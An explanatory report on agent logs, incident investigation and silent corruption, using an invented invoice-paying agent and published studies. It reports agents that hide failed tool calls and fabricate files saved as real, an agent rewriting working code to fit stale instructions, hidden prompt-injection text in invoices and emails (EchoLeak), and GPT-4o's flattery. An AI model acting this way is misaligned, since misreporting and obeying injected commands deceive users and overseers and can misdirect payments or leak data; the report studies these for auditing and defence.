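# Logs, incident investigation and unnoticed corruption in autonomous AI systems

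## What does an AI agent's log record, and who uses it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as file editors, email or databases. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep books, and a person usually looks at the result rather than each step. To find out later what the agent did, people have to start from its log, the stored record of its inputs, actions and outputs in time order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, lists several uses for such logs. People can use them to tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices, to trace the causes of harm in an audit or investigation, and to discover new kinds of behaviour that live monitoring should look for.

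Agent logs can be hard to rely on. The software that runs the agent usually writes the log too, so there is often no second record to compare it with. Some of the damage agents do also triggers no alert. If an agent changes a figure in a spreadsheet or saves a false note to its own memory, people may have no reason to open the log.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to read supplier invoices, enter them in its accounting ledger and schedule the payments. The agent's log in this example follows the pattern of logs in commercial products.

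The model takes in text and produces text. It runs on its developer's servers and cannot open a file or reach a bank by itself. It does these things through the harness, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model, including the tools. For an investigation, it helps to treat the tools separately from the harness, because a tool often connects to a system that keeps its own records. Here those systems are a document store, the accounting program and the bank's payment service.

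On the morning of 3 June, a clerk asks the agent to enter a new invoice from a supplier, Halden Print, and schedule the payment. The harness writes a first log entry, then sends the model the wholesaler's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the clerk's request. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The call has no effect until the harness runs the tool. The harness first checks whether the wholesaler's settings allow the call. If they do, it runs the tool, writes another log entry, and sends the model the output along with everything that went before. This repeats until the model replies with text and no tool call.

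| seq | time | run | event | tool | content | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | r-381 | user_prompt | | "Enter the new Halden invoice and schedule the payment." | |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | r-381 | tool_result | read_invoice | in: halden-0417.pdf; out: Halden Print, no. 0417, €4,180.00, due 30 June, account ending 7731 | accept, config |
| 3 | 09:14:16 | r-381 | tool_result | update_ledger | in: Halden Print, 0417, €4,180.00; out: row 2291 saved | accept, config |
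| 4 | 09:14:52 | r-381 | tool_decision | schedule_payment | in: €4,180.00, account ending 7731, 30 June | accept, user |
| 5 | 09:14:54 | r-381 | tool_result | schedule_payment | out: queued, ref. P-5518 | |
| 6 | 09:14:59 | r-381 | assistant_response | | "Entered invoice 0417 and scheduled payment for 30 June." | |

The fields are these:

- seq: the entry's position in the run
- time: when the harness wrote the entry, by the clock of the machine it runs on
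- run: an identifier shared by everything that followed from one request
- event: the kind of step (a person's request, a permission decision, a finished tool call, the model's text)
- tool: which tool the model called
- content: what went in and what came out
- decision: whether the call could go ahead, and whether the wholesaler's settings ("config") or a person ("user") decided that

The harness wrote all six entries, but the clerk supplied the text of entry 1, the model supplied the closing message and the arguments of each call, and the tools supplied the outputs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether an outsider can check an agent's record, also labels log passages by source, as the agent's own words, tool output that the harness filed, or material from a party outside the harness. The study used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks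 for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the model found none. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit.

The transcript contains the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies. It is the part of a log that people usually read first, but it can differ from what the harness did. According to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), this can happen when the harness never dispatches a command that the model requested, or returns only part of the output. The paper's system therefore attaches a monitor to selected harness functions. The monitor stores their arguments, return values and errors, and links them to the transcript by a run identifier. In the invoice case, the accounting program might have replied "row 2291 saved, warning: possible duplicate". If the harness cut off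 the reply after "saved", the transcript would not include the warning.

### What real products record by default

The wholesaler's log contains more detail than many operators get without changing a setting. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to logs from its office agent Cowork, describes the same kinds of event (prompts, requests to the model, permission decisions and tool results), but by default these contain only metadata. For a finished tool call, the metadata includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the size of the result in bytes. With these settings, the wholesaler could establish that schedule_payment ran successfully on 3 June, but the log would not include the amount or the account number.

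An operator can choose to include the content. In the current version of the guide, from November 2026, Anthropic puts that setting on each user's device, where the program that sends the events also runs by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, likewise leaves out prompt text, model responses and tool inputs by default. When tracing is on, it also times the wait for a permission decision separately from the tool's execution. A similar measurement for the invoice agent would show how many of the 36 seconds between entries 3 and 4 passed while the payment request waited for the clerk's approval.

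Privacy is the main reason for leaving content out, and it is a fair one, since a full log of invoice processing would include suppliers' bank details. Both products send their events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* make recording the messages to and from a model opt-in, with a warning that they probably contain personal data.

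When a Cowork session pauses and resumes, it keeps its identifier but restarts its sequence counter. An investigator who sorts the session's entries by sequence number alone will mix entries from before and after the pause.

### Who has a stake in the log

The wholesaler is the operator, which deploys the agent, chooses the settings and in most cases holds the log. The clerk is the user. The model developer trained the model and, in this case, also serves it, so every request passes through the developer's machines. The harness maker wrote the software that runs the loop, and so determined which events the log can contain. One company can have several of these roles, as Anthropic does for Cowork, where it is both model developer and harness maker.

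Halden Print, an affected third party, has no access to the log and may not know that an agent handles its invoices. It will learn of a mistake when the money doesn't arrive. An internal or external auditor checks the log against a rule or standard. A regulator can demand to see the log, or require the wholesaler to keep one, where the law gives it that power.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers and operators may hold system details and the model's written reasoning, which the people who report an incident often lack. When the paper was written, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Under the 30-day terms, if Halden complained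 in mid-July about an invoice that the agent handled on 3 June, the developer would already have deleted its copy.

### Hashes and signatures

Everyone except the log's holder works from a copy and needs a way to tell whether anyone has edited it. Two standard techniques help with this.

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest, which serves as a fingerprint. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute, gives the property that makes this useful: nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. An auditor who noted the digest of the log in June can compute it again in July, and if someone has meanwhile turned €4,180.00 into €4,810.00, the two will differ. (A hash chain applies the same idea entry by entry.)

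A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a text with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the text and that the text has not changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it.

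In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, but Metz (2026), in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reported no practical break. A more ordinary limitation is that hashing and signing protect a text only from the moment they are applied. If the harness had written €4,810.00 to begin with, the digest and the signature would still check out.

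### Logging, monitoring, auditing and investigation

Logging is the writing of entries during the run. Someone chooses which events and fields to record earlier, when configuring the harness. NIST's glossary defines an audit log as a chronological record of system activities, and an audit trail as a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation. A metadata-only log of the Halden payment would be an audit log but probably not an audit trail, since nobody could reconstruct from it where the money was to go.

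Monitoring means watching log entries as they arrive, in time to intervene. The wholesaler might run a small program that holds any payment to an account missing from its supplier file. The program needs the account number in the live data, so a log that omits content limits both monitoring and later investigation.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. An audit does not require that anything has gone wrong; an auditor may pick fifty payments to check each quarter. Auditing mostly takes place after a run, but some of it can be done earlier, and the paper describes what is possible at each stage. Before deployment, an auditor can inspect code and settings, and so learn that every payment needs a person's approval, but cannot see what the agent will do.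 During a run, software can observe live actions and write protected records of them, but only for what passes through the system it sits in. Afterwards, an auditor can gather surviving evidence from many systems, including the bank's, but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

An incident investigation starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes. Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They sort the possible causes into system factors (the agent's training and design), contextual factors (its task, tools and inputs) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it handled the information it had). They use "cognitive" for observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind. If Halden never receives its money, the document reader may have garbled a digit, someone may have sent a forged invoice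 with a different account number, or the model may have miscopied the number from a correct text. If the log includes the tool's output, entry 2 would help to distinguish a copying error by the model from the other two causes. Telling a garbled digit from a forgery would also require the original PDF.

### Why a log is not yet accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of "accountable" to mean little more than "open". Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes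 it because it distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition also covers ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right.

The wholesaler's log covers only a small part of this by providing information about conduct. It does not oblige the wholesaler to show that information to Halden or to justify letting an agent take account numbers straight from incoming invoices, and it gives nobody the power to order compensation. Bovens makes the same point about open government. He regards it as an important precondition of accountability but not a form of it, because publishing information does not mean that any particular body will scrutinise it. His actors are people and organisations, so the software that scheduled the payment cannot be one. The duty to explain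 therefore has to rest with the wholesaler or with one of the companies that supplied the model and the harness.

Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, meaning that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. This is close to true by definition in their sense of the word, but it seems too strong in Bovens's, since a court could hold the wholesaler to account using a bank statement and could count the missing log against the wholesaler. Without the log, though, the court has to rely more on the wholesaler's word for how the payment went wrong.

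Accountability in this sense also comes after the fact, and it requires someone to ask what happened. Halden, the supplier, will ask about a missing €4,180. If the agent had paid Halden correctly but booked the invoice under the wrong cost heading, Halden would have had no reason to complain, and the six log entries could have gone unread until someone deleted them.

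## How does corruption that nobody notices differ from harm that is visible?

Visible harm is damage that someone notices soon after it happens. A customer complains, a website goes down or a supplier doesn't get paid, and an investigation starts. The investigators know that something went wrong and roughly when, so they open the log to find out why. Unnoticed corruption is a wrong change to work, data, an agent's memory or a log that raises no alarm. The Halden invoice under the wrong cost heading is an example. The log may well contain the explanation, but nobody has a reason to look.

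Unnoticed corruption differs from visible harm mostly in its time to discovery, the time between a fault and the moment a person learns of it. Corruption becomes visible as soon as someone happens to see it. The distinction has little to do with how serious the damage is. Everyone in the office knows when the invoice agent crashes for an hour, but the crash does little damage. If the agent books printing costs under the wrong product line for two months unnoticed, the wholesaler may drop a product that was making money.

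### Corruption of the work, the memory and the log

When an error affects only an agent's work, such as a ledger row or a contract clause, someone can correct it once they find it. Corrupted memory is harder to repair. Many agents save notes between sessions or read a file of standing instructions at the start of each one. Suppose the invoice agent has saved a note that Halden Print's invoices belong under travel. As long as it follows that note, it will book every new Halden invoice wrongly, even if someone corrects the earlier entries in the ledger. The later runs look normal in the log, and the run in which the agent wrote the note is the oldest, so the wholesaler deletes its entries first when clearing out old logs.

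*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested how a bad stored file affects two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both agents worked on 40 software projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. Where the two conflicted, Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. One added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4% across both agents, and with it both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

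A corrupted log misleads the people who would look for the other two kinds of damage. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran scheduled jobs for its owner. When a weekly review job's call to a language model failed, a simple fallback program filled the review with leftover headings. The job then recorded in its status file that a model had produced the text, as it did after every run regardless of what had happened. The reviews looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks, and anyone who checked the status file would have seen a successful run.

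### Gray failure

Engineers of cloud systems met a similar problem before agents existed. As Wu recounts, Huang and colleagues described "gray failure" in 2017, in which a component gets worse while the software that should detect failures keeps reporting that it is healthy. They call the underlying condition "differential observability", meaning that the fault is visible to the application that depends on the component but not to the monitor. For instance, a monitor might send a storage server a tiny test message every few seconds and always get an answer, while customers' large files fail to save.

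The invoice agent's monitor receives signals such as the "row saved" reply and on-time payments, which all look fine even when the cost heading is wrong. Only someone who reads the row and knows what Halden sells can notice the fault. So for any fault, it helps to ask who could see it and whether that person is looking.

The cloud case is easier in one respect, because a customer whose files won't save will complain sooner or later, whereas a cost recorded under the wrong heading doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

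### An invented example: 60 days of invoices

This example uses invented numbers to show how time to discovery matters. The wholesaler's agent writes 200 ledger rows a day and gets 1 in 500 wrong, an average of 0.4 a day, though the payments themselves are correct. The wholesaler keeps the agent's logs for 30 days, and no law or contract requires it to keep them longer. After 60 days, a manager preparing a budget notices an odd figure and starts asking questions.

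| Discovery after | Rows written | Wrong rows | Wrong rows with a log | Wrong rows without a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 60 days | 12,000 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 90 days | 18,000 | 36 | 12 | 24 |

By day 60 there are 24 wrong rows, and the logs for half of them no longer exist. After day 30, the wholesaler can trace only 12 errors through the log at any time, however many more the agent makes. Tracing even those 12 requires a log that includes content, because a metadata-only log would leave out the heading the agent chose.

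If the agent instead crashes at ten in the morning, invoices pile up and a clerk notices before eleven. About 25 invoices are waiting by then, assuming 200 arrive evenly over an eight-hour day. The log of the last run is available, last night's backup is intact, and nobody has used a wrong figure. The investigator also knows where to look, since the log stops at the crash. The manager on day 60, by contrast, has one odd figure and 12,000 rows to check, and doesn't know whether there are other errors. Someone who read 20 random rows a week would need about 25 weeks, on average, to find a single wrong one.

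Over time, errors also spread into other documents. The accounting program will have produced a cost report for June from the wrong rows, and people will have copied figures from the report into budgets and presentations. Correcting the ledger doesn't correct those copies. Agents add more copies, because they often work from a stored extract of a document or from a search index. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a design for the files that office agents work on, is motivated by the problem that the extract, the index and the finished document can each come from a different version of the same file. An agent could then read the old heading from its extract after a person had corrected the original.

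Backups also become less useful the longer the corruption goes unnoticed. If the wholesaler keeps nightly backups for 14 days, the oldest one on day 60 dates from day 46 and already contains about 18 of the wrong rows. Restoring it would lose two weeks of good work and keep most of the damage. Evidence outside the log is also lost over time, because the model developer deletes its copy of the requests and the clerk forgets what was unusual about an invoice in June.

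The example assumes that errors are isolated and random. If the agent's memory contained a bad note, the errors would all involve one supplier. That would make them easier to find once someone had seen the pattern, but a single mistake could corrupt hundreds of rows.

### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much models damage documents over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026 and has 310 sets of working documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have cost too much, so the benchmark uses only edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them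 back into one ledger in date order in a new session with no memory of the first. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is an error.

For each domain the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares two versions. A recipe's score depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 costs a lot, while writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms costs nothing. The main measure is the reconstruction score after k interactions:

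RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k interactions (k/2 round trips), and sim is the similarity the program computes, reported below on a scale from 0 to 100. The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The documents were short, at a few thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and came with a larger set of related documents that weren't needed for the edits.

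All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the average score was about 50, and the three best models scored 80.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 71.5 (GPT 5.4). The headline figure that the best models corrupt 25% of a document's content comes from these three scores. It refers to a loss of 25 points on a weighted score, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the lines were wrong.

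Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only one of the 52 domains for which most models were ready (17 of 19), and the best model was ready for 11 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose.

Python's good result only concerns whether code survives being changed and changed back. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary maintenance instead, with three successive changes to each project, drawn from 50 real Python repositories. The main problem agents left for later agents was broken earlier behaviour, which made older tests fail. A failing test makes the damage visible, provided that the test exists and somebody runs it, but ledgers and contracts rarely have anything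 similar.

In DELEGATE-52, weaker models lost points mostly by leaving content out, which accounts for 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano. For the Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounts for only 22–27% of the loss, and the rest comes from content that is still there but wrong. A reader may notice a missing section at once because the document is shorter, but finding a changed figure takes careful checking. The better models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were hard to see.

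Most of the damage also came in a few large steps. Laban and colleagues call it a critical failure when a document loses at least ten points in one round trip, and these failures account for about 80% of the damage. For GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had a critical failure within the first two interactions and 55% had one by the twentieth. Someone who carefully checks the first few results, finds no errors and then stops checking will often miss a later critical failure.

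### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues write that errors "silently compound over time". In the usual sense of the word, as with interest, each round would take the same share of whatever is left. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip. If it kept 94.3% of the remaining score every time, it would have 0.943¹⁰ after ten, or about 56. The measured score was 71.5. The same calculation for other models gives the same kind of gap:

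| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Constant-rate prediction after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

The damage accumulates, but more and more slowly. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. In a longer run of 100 interactions, its score kept falling, from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100.

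Part of the slowing comes from the design of the test. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones, and repeated edits do less harm. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, its final score was 87, compared with 67 for a mixture of edits on the same documents. They expect ten different edits would have done more damage than they measured.

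Averaging can also make decay appear to slow. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half keep 88.6% of their content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3, but after ten it is 65, rather than the 56 it would be if every document kept 94.3% each time. The average decay slows even though no document's rate has changed, so some individual documents may have decayed at a constant rate. The averages don't support the idea that damage speeds up as it builds.

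The benchmark's evidence on what makes long runs worse is similarly mixed. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. Laban and colleagues say that document size and interaction length "compound multiplicatively", but the effect grew only about fivefold over ten times as many interactions. The effect of surplus documents fits their description better. Leaving out related documents that the edits didn't require raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after twenty.

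*NetlistBench* (2026) provides another check, using edits to text descriptions of electronic circuits. Each instruction contained between 3 and 15 interdependent edits, and the benchmark measured how often the result was correct. Claude's accuracy fell from 80% with 3 edits to 26% with 15, while a constant error rate per edit would predict 33%. Gemini's fell from 70% to 6%, compared with a prediction of 17%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 71% to 34%, compared with a prediction of 18%. Longer chains clearly do more harm, but the two benchmarks don't support a single formula for how much. An operator who wants to estimate the damage after 60 days would have to measure it at more than one point.

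### Tools, replies and newer models

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each edited document in full. An agent with tools could in principle change one line and leave the rest alone. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models in a simple harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower than they had without tools, by 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still wrote out much of the text themselves. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10%. A file that a model writes out again can pick up the same errors with or without a harness, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that mostly make small, targeted edits.

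Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up to the paper published on 15 May, calls its own benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. It reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. It gives no measurements for a production system, so how much the additional checks help remains open.

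*APEX-Accounting* (2026) offers some evidence that changing the harness alone may make little difference. It tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, on accounting tasks in two harnesses. The average score changed by 1.2 percentage points, or by 0.3 without one outlier. However, the scores measured whether the work met the task's criteria, and neither harness was included to test protection against corruption.

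The paper discusses the method's limits. It only works for reversible edits, which rules out summarising, deleting or improving the style of a text. It can't tell whether an error arose in the original edit or in its reversal. A model could score well by doing a poor first edit that was easy to reverse. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps, and it classified about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction. The real scores for the full tasks may therefore be somewhat lower. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the work between steps or asked for corrections, as many users would.

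The benchmark also doesn't compare the models with human editors. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) does, but on a different and smaller task, fixing the formatting of one object in a Word document. When every change was spelled out, nine people got 50.0% of the tasks completely right, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 62.9%. When they had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, the people got 34.0% and Claude Code got 40.7%. Careless errors in documents are therefore not new, but an agent makes them faster, and often in work that a person no longer reads line by line.

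DELEGATE-52 scores for models newer than GPT 5.4 don't seem to be public. Scores for OpenAI's models rose quickly up to that point, from 14.7 (GPT 4o) to 71.5 in 16 months, and current models probably do better. *DocOps* (2026), which had agents edit files in their native formats, still found that performance dropped substantially on longer tasks and that the problems included destructive changes.

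### Silent failures in a running assistant

A benchmark can't show how long corruption lasts in practice, because the researchers compare the documents immediately. Wu's study provides some figures on this for a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, kept a store of notes and sent its owner digests over messaging apps. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while all the automated indicators stayed green.

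The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The shortest began after the assistant wrote "task complete" notes into a file that looked like a scratch file but that the surrounding software used for control messages. From then on, the model answered every message with a fixed code, which the software removed before sending, so the owner received no replies.

The longest case lasted 60 days and involved backups. Copies to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access to scheduled jobs. The diagnostic tools hit the same restriction and returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu calls the 60 days a silence in one place and an investigation in another, and the owner spent weeks of them testing wrong explanations. The figure therefore seems to include time after someone knew there was a problem, and is better read as the time until anyone understood it.

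In four incidents a language model turned an error into a believable piece of writing, which Wu calls failing plausibly. The clearest case began with one malformed character in some collected text:

1. The character broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message.
2. A logging function printed the error to the same channel that carried the job's results, so the error messages went into a cache as if they were findings.
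3. A second model call, with instructions to look for themes in the findings, produced an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis had occurred.
4. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

The main repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel. This failure went beyond an ordinary gray failure, in which the person gets no sign of trouble, because the person got a false report that looked like normal good work. That is worse for an operator who relies on reading the output, since there is no gap or error code to notice.

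People reading the output still found about 70% of the failures, more than any other detection method in the study. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu admits that this comparison is partly circular, because a fault that an automated test catches before it does any damage never becomes a silent incident and so isn't in the study. The owner also seems to have been unusually attentive, and set aside half an hour each week to look at what the assistant had sent.

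The same caution applies to the study's best-known pair of numbers. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 cases (87%). The first figure is zero largely because of how incidents were selected for the study. The second is a judgement about whether the new checks cover the old faults, not a count of repeats they stopped. The reason the earlier checks failed is more informative. A check for wrong account numbers, for example, won't catch a wrong cost heading, and in 12 of the 15 cases nobody had thought to check for the type of fault that occurred.

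The study covers eight weeks of one system. The system's two operators, one of them Claude, classified the incidents themselves. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper. The data exclude failures that were still undiscovered in June, so silent failures may last longer than the published range suggests. Wu found that detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, and that ratio would probably be higher if the data included the missing cases.

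### Agents that hide failed steps

In Wu's cases the models worked from bad input that other software had passed to them. Agents can also receive a clear error message and leave it out of their report to the user. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested this by giving 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not honestly complete. In some tasks the tool for reading files was broken. In others the file had nothing to do with the question, or the requested file was unreadable and a readable one with a similar name lay next to it. Other tasks required the agent to download a document and use it, when the agent had no download tool or the document didn't exist.

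The researchers call it "upward deception" when the final report indicates success but the record of the run shows failure. The definition covers only this mismatch, not intent. They counted an agent as honest if it guessed and said so. GPT-5 judged the final answers.

| Situation | What the agent did | Average over 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | gave an answer without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
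| File irrelevant or incomplete | gave an answer without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Similar file next to an unreadable one | used the other file without telling the user | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| No download tool | made up the file and saved it as if real | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| Document does not exist | made up the file and saved it as if real | 45.0% | 0–70% |

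An invented file is a particularly bad form of corruption because it stays on the disk after the conversation ends. Later runs of the agent or other people may mistake it for the real document.

Ordinary features of a request raised the rate of unreported failures. Many of the tasks asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to report a problem. For the three models studied further, dropping the format cut the rate from around 90% to between 47.5% and 72.5%. Telling the agents explicitly not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the rates stayed between 25% and 50%.

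These percentages come from tasks built to fail, so they don't show how often an agent hides a failure in normal use. To estimate that, an operator would also need to know how often its tools break or its files are missing. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was one of the models tested but also helped write the tasks and judged the answers. GPT-5 never hid the failure when the document didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception, but it did so in 62.5% of cases when the file reader was broken.

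This type of hidden failure is often easy to confirm from the log, unlike a wrong cost heading. In several of the published runs, the agent's output includes lines such as "No results found!" shortly before it gives a definite answer. The user saw only the answer and had no reason to ask for the rest of the output.

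## What must a log contain for an operator to find out what happened?

Suppose the invoice agent now makes a mistake that somebody notices. Halden Print's account ends in 7731, but the bank paid its €4,180 into an account ending in 2208. Halden complains in mid-July, and the wholesaler opens the log.

At least four explanations fit the complaint. The model may have misread the invoice and taken the account number of a delivery firm also named on it. Someone may have hidden an instruction in the PDF, in white text on a white page, telling any software that reads it to pay 2208. The supplier may have changed the payment tool so that it now looks up the account itself and finds an outdated one. Or the clerk may have seen 2208 on the approval screen and clicked "accept".

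| Explanation | Where to look | Supports it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice | the PDF and the full text that the reading tool returned | 2208 appears as another firm's account | 2208 appears nowhere in the text |
| Hidden instruction | everything the model received before the call | the input contains an instruction to pay 2208 | the complete input contains no such instruction |
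| Changed tool | the tool's version and definition, the call's arguments, the bank's record | the model asked for 7731 and the bank received 2208 | the model asked for 2208 under an unchanged tool definition |
| Approval by a person | the approval record, with the text on the clerk's screen | the screen showed 2208 | the screen showed 7731, or no account number |

More than one explanation can be true. If the clerk approved a number the model had already got wrong, the approval explains why nobody stopped the payment, but not where the number came from. A changed tool can also mislead the model through its description, which the model reads before calling the tool, so the log should include the tool's definition as it stood on 3 June.

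An operator could not determine most of this from the six-entry log at the start of this report. The second entry summarises what the reading tool returned, so it could omit a hidden instruction. The fourth entry records that the clerk accepted the payment, but not what was on the screen.

Ezell and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to explain EchoLeak, a vulnerability found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, from public information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The investigators couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

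### Causes and the information that reveals them

Ezell and colleagues arrange their system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors as a chain that ends in the incident. System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next, and include human feedback in training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the harness. Contextual factors change with each use. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the framework divides them into four:

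- observation: the agent overlooks the line that gives Halden's account
- understanding: it takes the delivery firm's account for Halden's
- decision-making: it pays even though the number differs from the one in the supplier file
- action execution: it has the right number but puts it in the wrong field

A hidden instruction would involve all three kinds of cause. The harness didn't filter the invoice, the invoice contained malicious text, and the model treated that text as a command. Different people would have to fix each one. The harness maker can add a filter, the wholesaler can stop accepting invoices from unknown senders, and the model developer can train the model to ignore commands inside documents.

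System factors are the hardest for an operator to see. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's copy of one conversation would have shown the strange reply but not the changed prompt. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. It suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

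Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information, and separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators request it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | redacted logs, or the parts without sensitive data | all inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers |
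| System documentation and access | exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed | design and training documents, change logs and, for severe incidents, access to the same version of the system |
| Tool information | name, version, functions, instructions, access requirements, what the tool collects about users | what the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

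The wholesaler could fill in most of the first and third rows but very little of the second, because the model developer holds the training documents. The wholesaler's evidence is also stronger for some causes than others. User prompts and outside documents provide evidence about contextual factors, and the harness's component logs provide evidence about system factors. For cognitive errors, the framework relies on the model's reasoning, responses and actions, along with metadata and attempts to reconstruct the incident.

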